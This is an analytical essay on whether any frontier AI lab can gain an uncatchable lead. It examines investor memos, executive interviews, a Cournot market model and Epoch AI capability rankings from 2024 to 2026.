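In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital and Tiger Global. OpenAI asked them not to fund five companies it saw as close competitors, according to anonymous sources cited in Reuters' *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (2024). The request was not legally binding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024), which lists the companies as Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity, Glean and Safe Superintelligence, the lab Sutskever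 started after leaving OpenAI that May. Perplexity does web search and Glean does workplace search, so OpenAI was thinking about products as well as frontier models.

Nobody has published the exact wording of the request. But making it fits poorly with a belief that OpenAI's lead was already uncatchable, because a company has little reason to keep money away from rivals who could not catch up however much they spent. It has a good reason if it thinks they could catch up with more money. In that case, OpenAI was trying to raise a barrier to entry by making willing investors scarcer.

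The request also has a more ordinary explanation. Venture firms see confidential information about the companies they fund, so backing two competitors can be awkward. Clark's *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* describes the request as reasonable and once normal, but says it stood out because investors had begun to back several AI labs as a hedge. A press report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Asks Investors Not To Back Rival Startups* (2024) cites Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, which had each invested in both OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's rivals did not run out of money, and Anthropic's $65 billion round in 2026 was about ten times the size of the round in which OpenAI made the request.

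### "Compute is the ballgame"

OpenAI made a more explicit case against Anthropic in an April 2026 memo to investors, which Kim describes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The subject line was "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI put its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and planned for 30 by 2030. It estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. OpenAI wrote that even compared with the upper estimates, "our ramp is materially ahead and widening".

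OpenAI's reasoning resembles the loop that investors could read into Anthropic's deck. According to Futurism's *Bragging Rights*, OpenAI told investors that each generation of infrastructure would let it train more capable models, while better algorithms and hardware would make those models cheaper to run. A company short of compute also can't serve all the customers it could win, and Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI said Anthropic was in that position.

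But OpenAI's own figures show a modest lead. In 2025 it had 36% more capacity than it estimated Anthropic had. Its capacity was roughly tripling each year, so it would have reached Anthropic's estimated 2025 level only about three months earlier.

Whether the lead was "widening" also depends on whether it is measured in gigawatts or as a percentage. If Anthropic reaches 8 GW at the end of 2027, OpenAI would need just over 8.5 GW to exceed its 2025 lead of 0.5 GW, but almost 11 GW to keep its 36% advantage. If capability rises by a similar amount with each doubling of compute, the percentage is the better guide, and a lead can grow in gigawatts even as the number of months it represents falls.

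In the passages that became public, OpenAI predicted a growing advantage over Anthropic in computing power. It did not tell investors that Anthropic could never catch up. The prediction is a premise for claim (c), but it leaves out algorithms and data. The timing suggests that these mattered, because Anthropic was gaining ground despite its supposed shortage of computing power. OpenAI sent the memo just after Anthropic had announced a more powerful model, Mythos, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) points out.

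### SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 1 June as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It told investors that the companies that best integrate models and compute are "best positioned to win the AI race". It expects cost per token (the small unit of text that a model reads or writes) to determine which companies those are. SpaceX says cheaper tokens allow more training, bigger models and lower prices, which attract users, and it calls the result a "self-reinforcing advantage".

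It also calls this a network effect, which is a stretch because the advantage it describes is lower cost. For that advantage to reinforce itself, more users would have to make tokens even cheaper, and the summary of the prospectus doesn't explain how they would. Extra revenue could pay for better data centres, but SpaceX's AI business wasn't bringing in enough. In 2025 it had $3.2 billion of revenue, an operating loss of $6.4 billion and $12.7 billion of capital spending. SpaceX's satellite internet service was profitable and could cover some of this, as advertising does at Google.

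SpaceX's strongest claim is about data centres in orbit, where solar power is nearly constant. It calls them a challenge that "only we can solve at scale in the near term". SpaceX has a real lead here, having launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023. If orbital computing became much cheaper than computing on Earth and nobody else could launch enough satellites, rivals might be unable to match SpaceX's costs.

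Both conditions are far off. SpaceX expects to launch the first AI satellites in 2028 at the earliest. Its goal of adding 100 GW a year would require launching about a million metric tons annually, about 135 times all the mass it had put into orbit up to March 2026. It acknowledges that some of its plans involve technologies that do not exist yet, and that new, well-funded competitors may appear in a "highly competitive" AI industry.

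Two other facts make a permanent lead look less likely. SpaceX advertises that Grok, xAI's model, reached frontier performance on a benchmark of hard science questions within two years of its first release, sooner than other leading companies' models had. This shows that a rich newcomer could catch up with established labs in at least one area. SpaceX also rents scarce computing power to a competitor, Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Three months of that rent is more than four times the $818 million that SpaceX's whole AI business earned in the first quarter of 2026. As long as the owners of data centres are willing to rent them to rivals, owning the most compute is a weak way of keeping those rivals behind.

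### Statements that only resemble the claim

Two statements from July 2024 sound similar but do not claim that rivals could not catch up. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told analysts on an earnings call that the risk of investing too little in AI was much greater than the risk of investing too much. He reasoned that if Google built too many data centres, it could use them for something else. Pichai was comparing two possible mistakes, and a company with five equally good competitors could make the same argument, because running out of capacity for a year would send its customers to them.

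That same week, Altman published an essay in the *Washington Post* about whether democratic or authoritarian countries would shape the future of AI. He described a contest between groups of countries, each of which could contain any number of labs. He also warned that America's lead was not guaranteed because authoritarian governments would spend heavily to overtake it, which implies that rivals could catch up.

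### What each statement predicted

OpenAI's 2024 request to investors has no row here because it contained no known prediction.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Prediction | Closest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and December 2018 | Musk, private emails to OpenAI's founders | OpenAI will be irrelevant next to Google unless it changes drastically and gets billions a year | (c), with a condition |
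| June 2023 | Altman, on stage in India | A small startup cannot compete with OpenAI at training foundation models | (b), for newcomers with little money |
| May 2025 | Altman, letter to employees | None for the future; a single dominant AGI effort had once looked possible | (a) or (c), as a possibility he had dropped |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, memo to investors | OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in compute will grow | A premise for (c) |
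| June 2026 | SpaceX, share prospectus | Cheap compute will reinforce AI leadership, and only SpaceX can soon build it in orbit at scale | (c), if orbital data centres work |

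## Which lab leaders expect several firms to survive?

Dario Amodei, whose company wrote the 2023 deck, has also given the most detailed argument that frontier AI will not have a single winner. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he predicted "three, maybe four" players, as in cloud computing. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also expect strong competition to last. All three make an exception for AI that can keep learning or improve itself, but they disagree about what would happen in that case.

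### Amodei's comparison with cloud computing

Amodei thinks monopolies like Facebook's usually come from network effects, while very high entry costs lead to industries with a few firms. He puts AI in the second group. He gives the example of a newcomer seeking $100 billion to enter cloud computing. An investor who agrees is risking the money and also betting that the newcomer can learn to do everything the established firms already do. Patel added, and Amodei agreed, that the newcomer would lower profit margins for every firm, including itself. An industry can therefore stay profitable for years without attracting new firms.

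"Three, maybe four" presumably refers only to the leading firms, since smaller providers still receive about a third of cloud spending. If AI followed the same pattern, smaller labs would survive too.

Amodei expects AI models to differ from one another more than cloud services do. He said that Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, and that even within coding they suit different kinds of work. Such differences affect profits because, if some customers prefer Claude, Anthropic can charge a little more than OpenAI without losing all of them. When two products are identical, customers buy the cheaper one, and sellers with spare capacity can undercut each other until the price barely covers running costs.

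His distinction between network effects and entry costs oversimplifies the industry. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) responds to scholars who think AI has both, because user data improves a model and a better model attracts more users. If that loop were strong, cloud computing would be a poor comparison for AI.

### The Cournot equilibrium

Amodei cited the Cournot equilibrium, a standard model of a market with few sellers, to explain why a few competing firms would still make money. He said that if three firms each act rationally and independently, profit margins do not fall to zero.

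In the model, *n* identical firms each choose how much to sell. If they sell *Q* units in total, the price is *P* = *a* − *bQ*, where *a* is the price at which nobody buys and *b* is how much the price falls with each extra unit. Every unit costs *c* to produce. If a firm selling *q* units sells one more, it gains *P* − *c* on the extra unit but loses about *b* on each of the other *q* units, because the price drops. It stops adding units when the gain equals the loss, at *P* − *c* = *bq*.

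All the firms are alike, so *Q* = *nq*. Substituting this into the price gives *a* − *bnq* − *c* = *bq*, and each firm therefore sells

*q* = (*a* − *c*) / (*b*(*n* + 1)).

Its profit before fixed costs is the margin *bq* times the quantity *q*, which comes to

(*a* − *c*)² / (*b*(*n* + 1)²).

In this example, *a* = 100, *b* = 1 and *c* = 20, and each firm has a fixed cost of 300. For a lab, the fixed cost would include training the model.

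| Firms | Each sells | Price | Each earns before fixed costs | Each keeps after a fixed cost of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 711 | 411 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 400 | 100 |
| 4 | 16 | 36 | 256 | −44 |

With three firms, none can earn more by changing only its own output. If one sells 21 units instead of 20, the price drops to 39 and it earns 21 × 19 = 399 instead of 400. As in Amodei's account of the cloud business, a fourth firm can see that the other three each make a profit of 100, but it stays out because it would lose 44 by joining them.

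But the three-firm result depends on the fixed cost being between 256 and 400. With a fixed cost of 200 there would be room for four firms, and with 800 there would be room for only one. The size of the market matters just as much. If customers wanted twice as much at every price (*b* = 0.5), five firms could cover a fixed cost of 300. If the fixed cost doubled as well, there would be room for only three. So Amodei's forecast depends on costs and the market growing at roughly similar rates. Korinek and Vipra left open whether they will, and the Cournot model can't answer that question.

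The Cournot model also leaves out three things that matter a great deal in AI, one of which is changing quality. Its firms all sell the same product forever and take the fixed cost as given, whereas labs choose how much to spend on a better AI model, and each has a reason to outspend the others. If a bigger market leads every lab to spend more on training, the number of labs may stay small however much the market grows.

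The model also leaves out learning, so no firm in it gets better with experience or uses this year's product to build next year's. Because the firms are equal by assumption, the model can't produce an uncatchable lead, so it isn't evidence against one.

The third is that labs have to order data centres a year or two before they know what demand will be, whereas Cournot's firms know demand when they choose their output. Ordering early helps Amodei's argument in one way, because a lab whose chips are all in use has little reason to start a price war. But it also makes mistakes expensive. Suppose the three firms have each committed to the fixed cost of 300 and demand then turns out weaker, with *a* = 70 instead of 100. Each earns 156 before the fixed cost, so a profit of 100 becomes a loss of 144.

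### Patel's objections

Patel pointed out that AI already had three leading firms and that they weren't making a profit. Amodei blamed the rising cost of training each new model, and he expects the losses to end when that cost levels off. Compute is growing about threefold a year, but he thinks the economy will grow by only 10–20% a year even with powerful AI, so at some point there will not be enough money to keep scaling up. He also described a lab in a steadier market, again with invented numbers. It spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for serving customers, and makes a $50 billion profit because those customers pay it $150 billion.

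Patel doubted that such a market could last. He said a lab that stopped training new models would make a profit for "two months" and then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. A lab can charge more or less depending on how good the alternative is. He concluded that labs can stay profitable only if progress never stops. Amodei disagreed and answered with the cloud comparison.

That answer is incomplete, because a company that leaves Amazon's cloud has to rent from another provider or build its own data centre, while one that stops paying for Claude can switch to another lab or run an open-weight model. If frontier progress stopped, open-weight models would probably catch up. The labs would then depend on the differences in style and skill that Amodei described, on their reputations, and on running models more cheaply than others. This might be enough for a modest profit,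 but it's a weaker position than cloud providers have.

Amodei then raised an objection himself. If AI models could make other AI models, the ability to build them might spread through the whole economy. Anyone could then build anything, leaving "no moat around anything at all". (A moat is an advantage that protects a company from competitors.) He added that this would commoditise everything at once, not just AI, and that it was a long way off, well after what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

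Patel thought the problem might come sooner, because AI research depends heavily on raw intelligence, which would become abundant, and because few technologies today spread as fast as new AI algorithms. Amodei replied that AI research involves more than coding and that some parts of it are not speeding up much. That is a reason to expect the change to take longer, but not to expect rivals to stop copying each other's algorithms.

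The usual argument for an uncatchable lead starts from AI that builds AI. Amodei's exception starts from the same premise, but in his version nearly everyone gets such AI and the leading firms lose their advantage.

### The Google memo

The best-known argument against any lasting advantage came from a Google engineer, not an executive. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) identified him as Luke Sernau and reported that he shared the document inside Google in early April 2023, around the time Anthropic's deck leaked. Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad made it public on 4 May, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023), in SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter that Patel founded. (He is not the podcaster.) Patel and Ahmad stressed that the document was one employee's opinion, and that neither they nor the other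 researchers they had asked agreed with it.

Sernau thought open-source developers were overtaking Google and OpenAI while the two companies watched each other. In early March someone had leaked LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared only with researchers. Within weeks, volunteers were running versions of it on phones and laptops. Sernau wrote that open-source developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.

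Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of adjusting a trained model that takes little computing power, made much of this possible. A model's parameters are stored in large tables of numbers. LoRA trains two thin tables whose product is the change to a large table, instead of learning a separate change for every number. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, a full update has about 16.8 million numbers. Two thin tables with a width of 8 have 65,536 in total, 256 times fewer. Developers can also stack these updates, so one person can add dialogue skills and another reasoning. Sernau concluded that many quick improvements to small models would beat occasional retraining of giant ones.

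He also doubted that secrecy would help, because Google's researchers kept leaving for competitors and taking what they knew with them. He too argued that a lead could be impossible to close, but he gave that lead to the open-source volunteers, writing that Google "should not expect to be able to catch up" if it competed with them directly.

Sernau's argument is weak because his price of a few hundred dollars covered only adjusting LLaMA, a model Meta had already paid to train. Vicuna, one of his main examples, cost its makers $300 and used conversations that people had had with ChatGPT. Sernau was measuring the cost of following the frontier, which is much lower than the cost of advancing it. His evidence that the followers had nearly caught up was also thin. Vicuna's makers had used GPT-4 to grade the answers, a method Sernau himself called "suspect".

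Sernau's most testable prediction was that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were "comparable in quality". In *The moat is moot*, Nicolas (2026) looked at OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models. In October 2026 the average token from a closed model cost 6.2 times as much as one from an open model. Developers still bought about three in ten of their paid tokens from closed models, which received 72% of the spending. Sernau was right that open models would become popular and stay close behind closed ones, but many customers will pay a lot to avoid the gap, which Nicolas puts at about four months.

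### Nadella on multiple winners

Microsoft trains some of its own models, but it is mainly a cloud provider, software company and investor in OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has repeatedly argued against the idea of a single winner. In a November 2025 interview, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, the hosts pressed him on coding assistants. One of them, Dylan Patel, said that Microsoft's share of that market had dropped from well over half to less than a quarter in a year, while the market had grown about tenfold, to a run-rate of $5–6 billion.

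Nadella replied that a smaller share of a much bigger market could still be a better business, as had happened to Microsoft in the move to cloud computing. He said "there are multiple winners" and that some competitors could succeed alongside Microsoft, so there did not need to be "just one winner and one subscription". He was talking about products for programmers, a narrower subject than frontier models.

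Satya Nadella said a company that only makes models may suffer a "winner's curse", because after the hard work its innovation is "one copy away" from becoming a commodity. He expects that there will always be a fairly capable open-source model, and that a company with its own data and a good product can build on it. In January 2026 he added that businesses could use several models or make smaller ones through distillation, according to The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026).

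This would suit Microsoft, which is building a service that lets programmers use agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others through one subscription. The more interchangeable those agents are, the stronger Microsoft's position is. Nadella also makes a political argument, warning that the public would not tolerate a small group of companies capturing the value of AI, according to Outlook Business' *Satya Nadella Has a Warning for AI's Biggest Players*. But the history of search and social media suggests that public anger might not stop a market from concentrating.

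Nadella conceded one case in which a single firm would win. Patel asked him about a model that learns on the job and combines what all its copies have learned. Nadella replied that if one model were the most widely used in the world, saw all the data and learned continuously, "that's game set match", as quoted in the forum post *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*. He didn't think this was happening, and gave coding as an example of a field where people use several models. His scenario is close to a network effect, because each customer's use would make the model better for all the others.

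### Zuckerberg on short leads

Mark Zuckerberg called AI "likely the most competitive industry in history" in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on 10 August 2026. He wrote that companies copy each other's innovations within months, but that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced at a given price.

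If Zuckerberg is right, claim (c), that the leader will become uncatchable, is false at present. Claim (a), that one firm will take nearly all sales, could still come true if the same lab stayed two months ahead and most customers switched to the best model. Zuckerberg had a reason to stress how short leads are, because he was arguing against rules that would delay American models by even a month.

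Zuckerberg also wants there to be several frontier labs for safety reasons, because their models would have different values and could check each other. He didn't predict how many labs there would be. He plans to contribute by releasing open-weight models again. A year earlier, he had written that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, 2025). Alongside the 2026 essay, Meta said it was opening the weights of Muse Glimmer and would do the same for a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Zuckerberg also defended distillation, on the principle that anyone may learn from what they can observe.

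Zuckerberg makes an exception for recursive self-improvement. He imagines an AI that finds ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. A lab with that AI and just over 1% of the world's compute would have more effective compute than everyone else combined. He thinks a balance could survive if several labs made this advance at around the same time.

### Hassabis and Altman

Comments by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sometimes come up in this debate, but they don't include a prediction about how many firms will survive. In July 2023, he told The Verge that he thought the Google memo was real. He had not read it in detail, but "I disagree with the conclusions from that", he said, in an article reproduced by techyes. He presumably thinks Google has some lasting advantage, which is consistent with expecting it either to win everything or to be one of five surviving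 firms.

In February 2026 Sam Altman told CNBC that the progress of Chinese technology companies was "remarkable". He said they were near the frontier in some areas and behind in others, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China's AI Rise 'Remarkable'* (2026). The headline of Thairath Online's *China is Becoming a Tech Front-runner* (2026) attributes to him the claim that the race has no clear winner, but he doesn't say this in any of his quoted remarks. He was describing how close the competitors were at the time, so his 2025 letter to OpenAI's employees, which refers to a "world of many great AGI companies", is much better evidence that he expects more than one firm to succeed.

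### Does Amodei's 2026 view contradict the deck?

If the "companies" in the 2023 deck meant a small group that newcomers could not join, the deck's prediction fits well with that of "three, maybe four" firms protected by a high cost of entry, and both are versions of claim (b).

If the deck meant that one lab would take an uncatchable lead, that is hard to reconcile with Amodei's description of Claude, GPT and Gemini as better than one another at different things. Other firms could in theory survive behind such a leader by selling cheaper models.

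Some people in Silicon Valley still believe that Amodei expects a single winner. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point", which would go far beyond winning the AI market. An Anthropic executive called the claim "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). The claim is second-hand at best, and nobody has produced a recording or named a witness.

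Amodei responded on X that AI "*structurally*" tends to concentrate power, mainly because of the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more compute and data. He thinks open-weight models help only somewhat, since they shift power towards whoever has the most chips. According to Kahn, he also said this was very different from claiming that only one or a few companies would exist. He seems to have meant companies in the whole economy, so the remark doesn't conflict with his forecast of three or four leading labs. Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that he had said in February he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with this concentration of power.

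The reason for expecting newcomers to fail did change between 2023 and 2026. In the deck, they would be unable to catch up. In the interview, a newcomer with $100 billion and enough skill might catch up but wouldn't find it worth the money. That is a weaker barrier because it stops only those who need to make a profit. A government might pay for a lab for security, and a rich company might do so to avoid depending on a competitor. In the Cournot example, a fourth firm needs a subsidy of only 44 to stay in the market. The other three then also earn only 256 each, which doesn't cover their fixed costs.

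## Did the makers of the best 2025 and 2026 models pull out of reach?

No lab has stayed out of its rivals' reach since the beginning of 2025. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has passed from one lab to another at least seven times, and after January 2025 the leader was never more than about four months ahead of its nearest rival. So far, this is strong evidence against claim (c), that the leader's advantage will become uncatchable. Claim (b), that the leading group will be closed to newcomers, fits the evidence better. Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have held the top score since GPT-4 came out, and the two newcomers that came closest later fell further behind.

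### How Epoch AI combines the tests

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, such as a set of maths problems or programming tasks. Comparing labs on a single benchmark can mislead, because a model can be excellent at maths and mediocre at code, and a test no longer distinguishes good models once they all get nearly everything right. Simple averages don't work well either, because few models have taken the same tests.

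Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the statistics, which come from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

If *C* equals *D*, the model should get half the marks. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. A model ranks highly if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets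 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

The scores are imprecise. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3, with a 90% interval from 158.4 to 170.3, which is much wider than many of the leads between models. Some of this uncertainty is about how far the scale stretches above GPT-5. That probably moves all the top models together, so their ranking is more reliable than the intervals suggest. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. It is therefore better to convert a gap into time, using the recent trend of 14 points a year.

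### Which lab had the top score

The table covers models the labs had released. The scores up to June 2026 come from a single Epoch AI dataset, and Epoch AI reported the later ones in the following months.

| From | Lab in front | Models | Highest score | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI | o1 | 143 | 98 |
| 25 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145 | 22 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 150 | 216 |
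| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro and its successors up to GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 265 |
| 2 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 1 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 166, later revised to 169 | 67 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | about 8 |
| By 17 November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, roughly level | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | |

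That makes seven changes of leader before the tie, two of them a day apart. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 2 September, as 李 reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day. The count could also be nine, because Epoch AI ranked Claude Fable 5 first when Anthropic released it in June 2026, with 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, according to ProPakistani. Epoch AI recalculates its scores as it adds tests and models, and in its later data GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points.

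Despite the changes in the lead, OpenAI held it on these scores, alone or tied, for about nine-tenths of the time from January 2025 to the release of Fable 5.2. Epoch AI stresses how short leads have become. GPT-4 was on top for 352 days, no model since has led for 100, and the median lead is about seven weeks. But Epoch AI measures leads by model, and OpenAI's new models often replaced its own at the top. OpenAI once led for 265 days in a row, and someone who expected a persistent leader could fairly cite that run.

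OpenAI did not have a large lead after January 2025. Its widest margin came in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro was five points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic closed the gap in less than seven weeks. In 2023, GPT-4 was about 6.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude 2, and points took longer to gain then. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, so GPT-4's margin was equal to roughly ten months of progress. Leads have become shorter since 2023, when they should have become longer if the makers of the best models were pulling away.

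### The November 2026 releases

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index when Anthropic released it on 9 November. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the previous high at 169, which GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had shared in October. At a rate of 14 points a year, the five-point lead equals 4.3 months of progress, one of the two biggest leads since R1. On the day of the release, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called competing models from OpenAI and Google "inevitable" and expected them soon. OpenAI's came within about a week. On 17 November Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, named GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 as the top two models on the index.

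OpenAI must have been training GPT-6.2 Astra while Anthropic was finishing Fable 5.2, because it couldn't have done four months of work in eight days. On release day, a new model competes with rivals that are weeks or months old, which makes the gap between the labs look bigger than it is. GPT-6 Astra was 67 days old on 9 November. At the usual trend, 67 days is worth about 2.6 points, or half of Anthropic's lead.

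Other tests put different models in front, so which one is the leader depends partly on which tests one adds up. In September Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra two points above Fable 5.1, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it five points below on a different index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra a record 170 for maths but only 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. This fits Amodei's remark that Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things.

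### DeepSeek R1 and the gap behind the leaders

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese lab founded in 2023 with a hedge fund's money, released an open-weight model called R1. It was a reasoning model, trained by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released the first such model, o1-preview, four months earlier. R1 scored 139.7, against 142.7 for the full version of o1, released in December. No model released before o1 had scored as high as R1, so by that measure DeepSeek was about one month behind.

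R1 was also cheap to train. Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $7 million by the arithmetic used earlier for Anthropic's planned model. DeepSeek put the final run for the underlying model at $5.6 million, not counting research or failed attempts. Investors wondered whether labs needed so many chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Four weeks after R1's release, xAI released Grok 3, which had used about 100 times as much compute as R1 and scored 139.1.

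On Epoch AI's scores, no maker of open-weight models, including DeepSeek, has since come closer to the leading models than DeepSeek did with R1. Many people had taken R1 as proof that nobody could keep a lead. The last column below gives the time since a leading model first scored at least as high.

| Model | Lab | Released | Score | Leader's score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 1 |
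| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 133.0 | 144.9 | 7 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Mistral | May 2025 | 135.3 | 147.1 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 147.1 | 147–150 | 3 |
| V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 146.6 | 153.4 | 8 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 154.6 | 157.9 | 4 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | xAI | April 2026 | 148.9 | 157.9 | 8 |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 149.7 | 161.3 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 152.7 | 161.3 | 7 |

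Over 15 months, DeepSeek went from one month behind to nine months behind. Other Chinese labs did better. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was seven months behind, and dividing its gap of 8.6 points by 14 points a year gives the same result. The best Chinese model of any kind, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was six months behind when it came out in May. Epoch AI's newest estimate covers only cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of the index, between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Nicolas estimated a shorter lag, about four months, for open models in general.

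The gap behind the leaders has not closed since early 2025, and by most of these figures it has widened. But claim (c) is about rivals that can't catch up however much they spend, and these rivals spend far less than the leaders. American export controls also limit which chips Chinese labs can buy. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right, DeepSeek's V4 Pro roughly matched GPT-5's score with about a seventh of the training compute. A lab's seven-month lag on a fraction of the leaders' budget is therefore little evidence of what it could do with the same budget.

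### Newcomers, exits and comebacks

No lab founded since 2023 has reached the top group and stayed there. xAI came closest. In July 2025 its Grok 4 model tied with OpenAI's o3, behind only OpenAI's o3-pro and ahead of every Google and Anthropic model. But by April 2026 Grok 4.3 was nine points below the leader, and three days after Grok 4.3 came out, Moonshot, a Chinese lab also founded in 2023, released an open-weight model that scored higher. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were at the top of Epoch AI's standings.

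Musk's money could explain xAI's rise, but DeepSeek is harder to reconcile with claim (b) because it got within a month of the frontier with far less. Both cases show that labs could still join the leading group in 2025. Their later decline suggests that joining once is easier than paying for each new generation of models. Money can't have been xAI's only problem, though, since Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Grok 4's training compute is 5×10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5.

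Other newcomers have been further behind. Mistral, the French newcomer from the 2024 forum debate, was eight months behind in May 2025. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started in 2025, released a open-weight model called Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 20 on its index. GPT-6 Astra had 61 in September. But Inkling 2 Mini was deliberately small, so its score is weak evidence of how good a model Thinking Machines can make.

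Some labs gave up. Inflection, founded in 2022, raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Adept, also founded in 2022, lost its leaders and much of its team to Amazon three months later. Both still had technical ideas, but they would have had to raise far more money to compete with companies that already had customers. Branwen's description of a third firm that can get close but has few reasons to try fits them fairly well.

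The history of the established labs is harder to square with the stronger reading of the 2023 deck, in which a lab that falls behind can't return. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and was seven months behind. A year later its new model, Muse Spark, was four months behind, and in September 2026 a later version was about level with GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' coding index, where Fable 5.1 led by three points. Anthropic was almost six points behind GPT-5 in August 2025 and has since led. Google's newest model in early September 2026 scored 157, about nine to twelve points below GPT-6 Astra. On 13 October it released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166 and was only three points behind. (The 157 belonged to a Flash model, Google's smaller and cheaper line, so Google as a lab was probably never that far back.)

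All three companies could pay for several expensive generations of models in a row. Their recoveries are good evidence that a leader can be caught, but much weaker evidence that a startup could do it.

### How followers keep up

Ideas spread quickly even when their inventors try to keep them secret. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. By the end of February 2025, Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic had all released reasoning models. Knowing that the approach worked apparently helped them a lot. DeepSeek published its method along with R1's weights, which saved everyone else much of the remaining effort.

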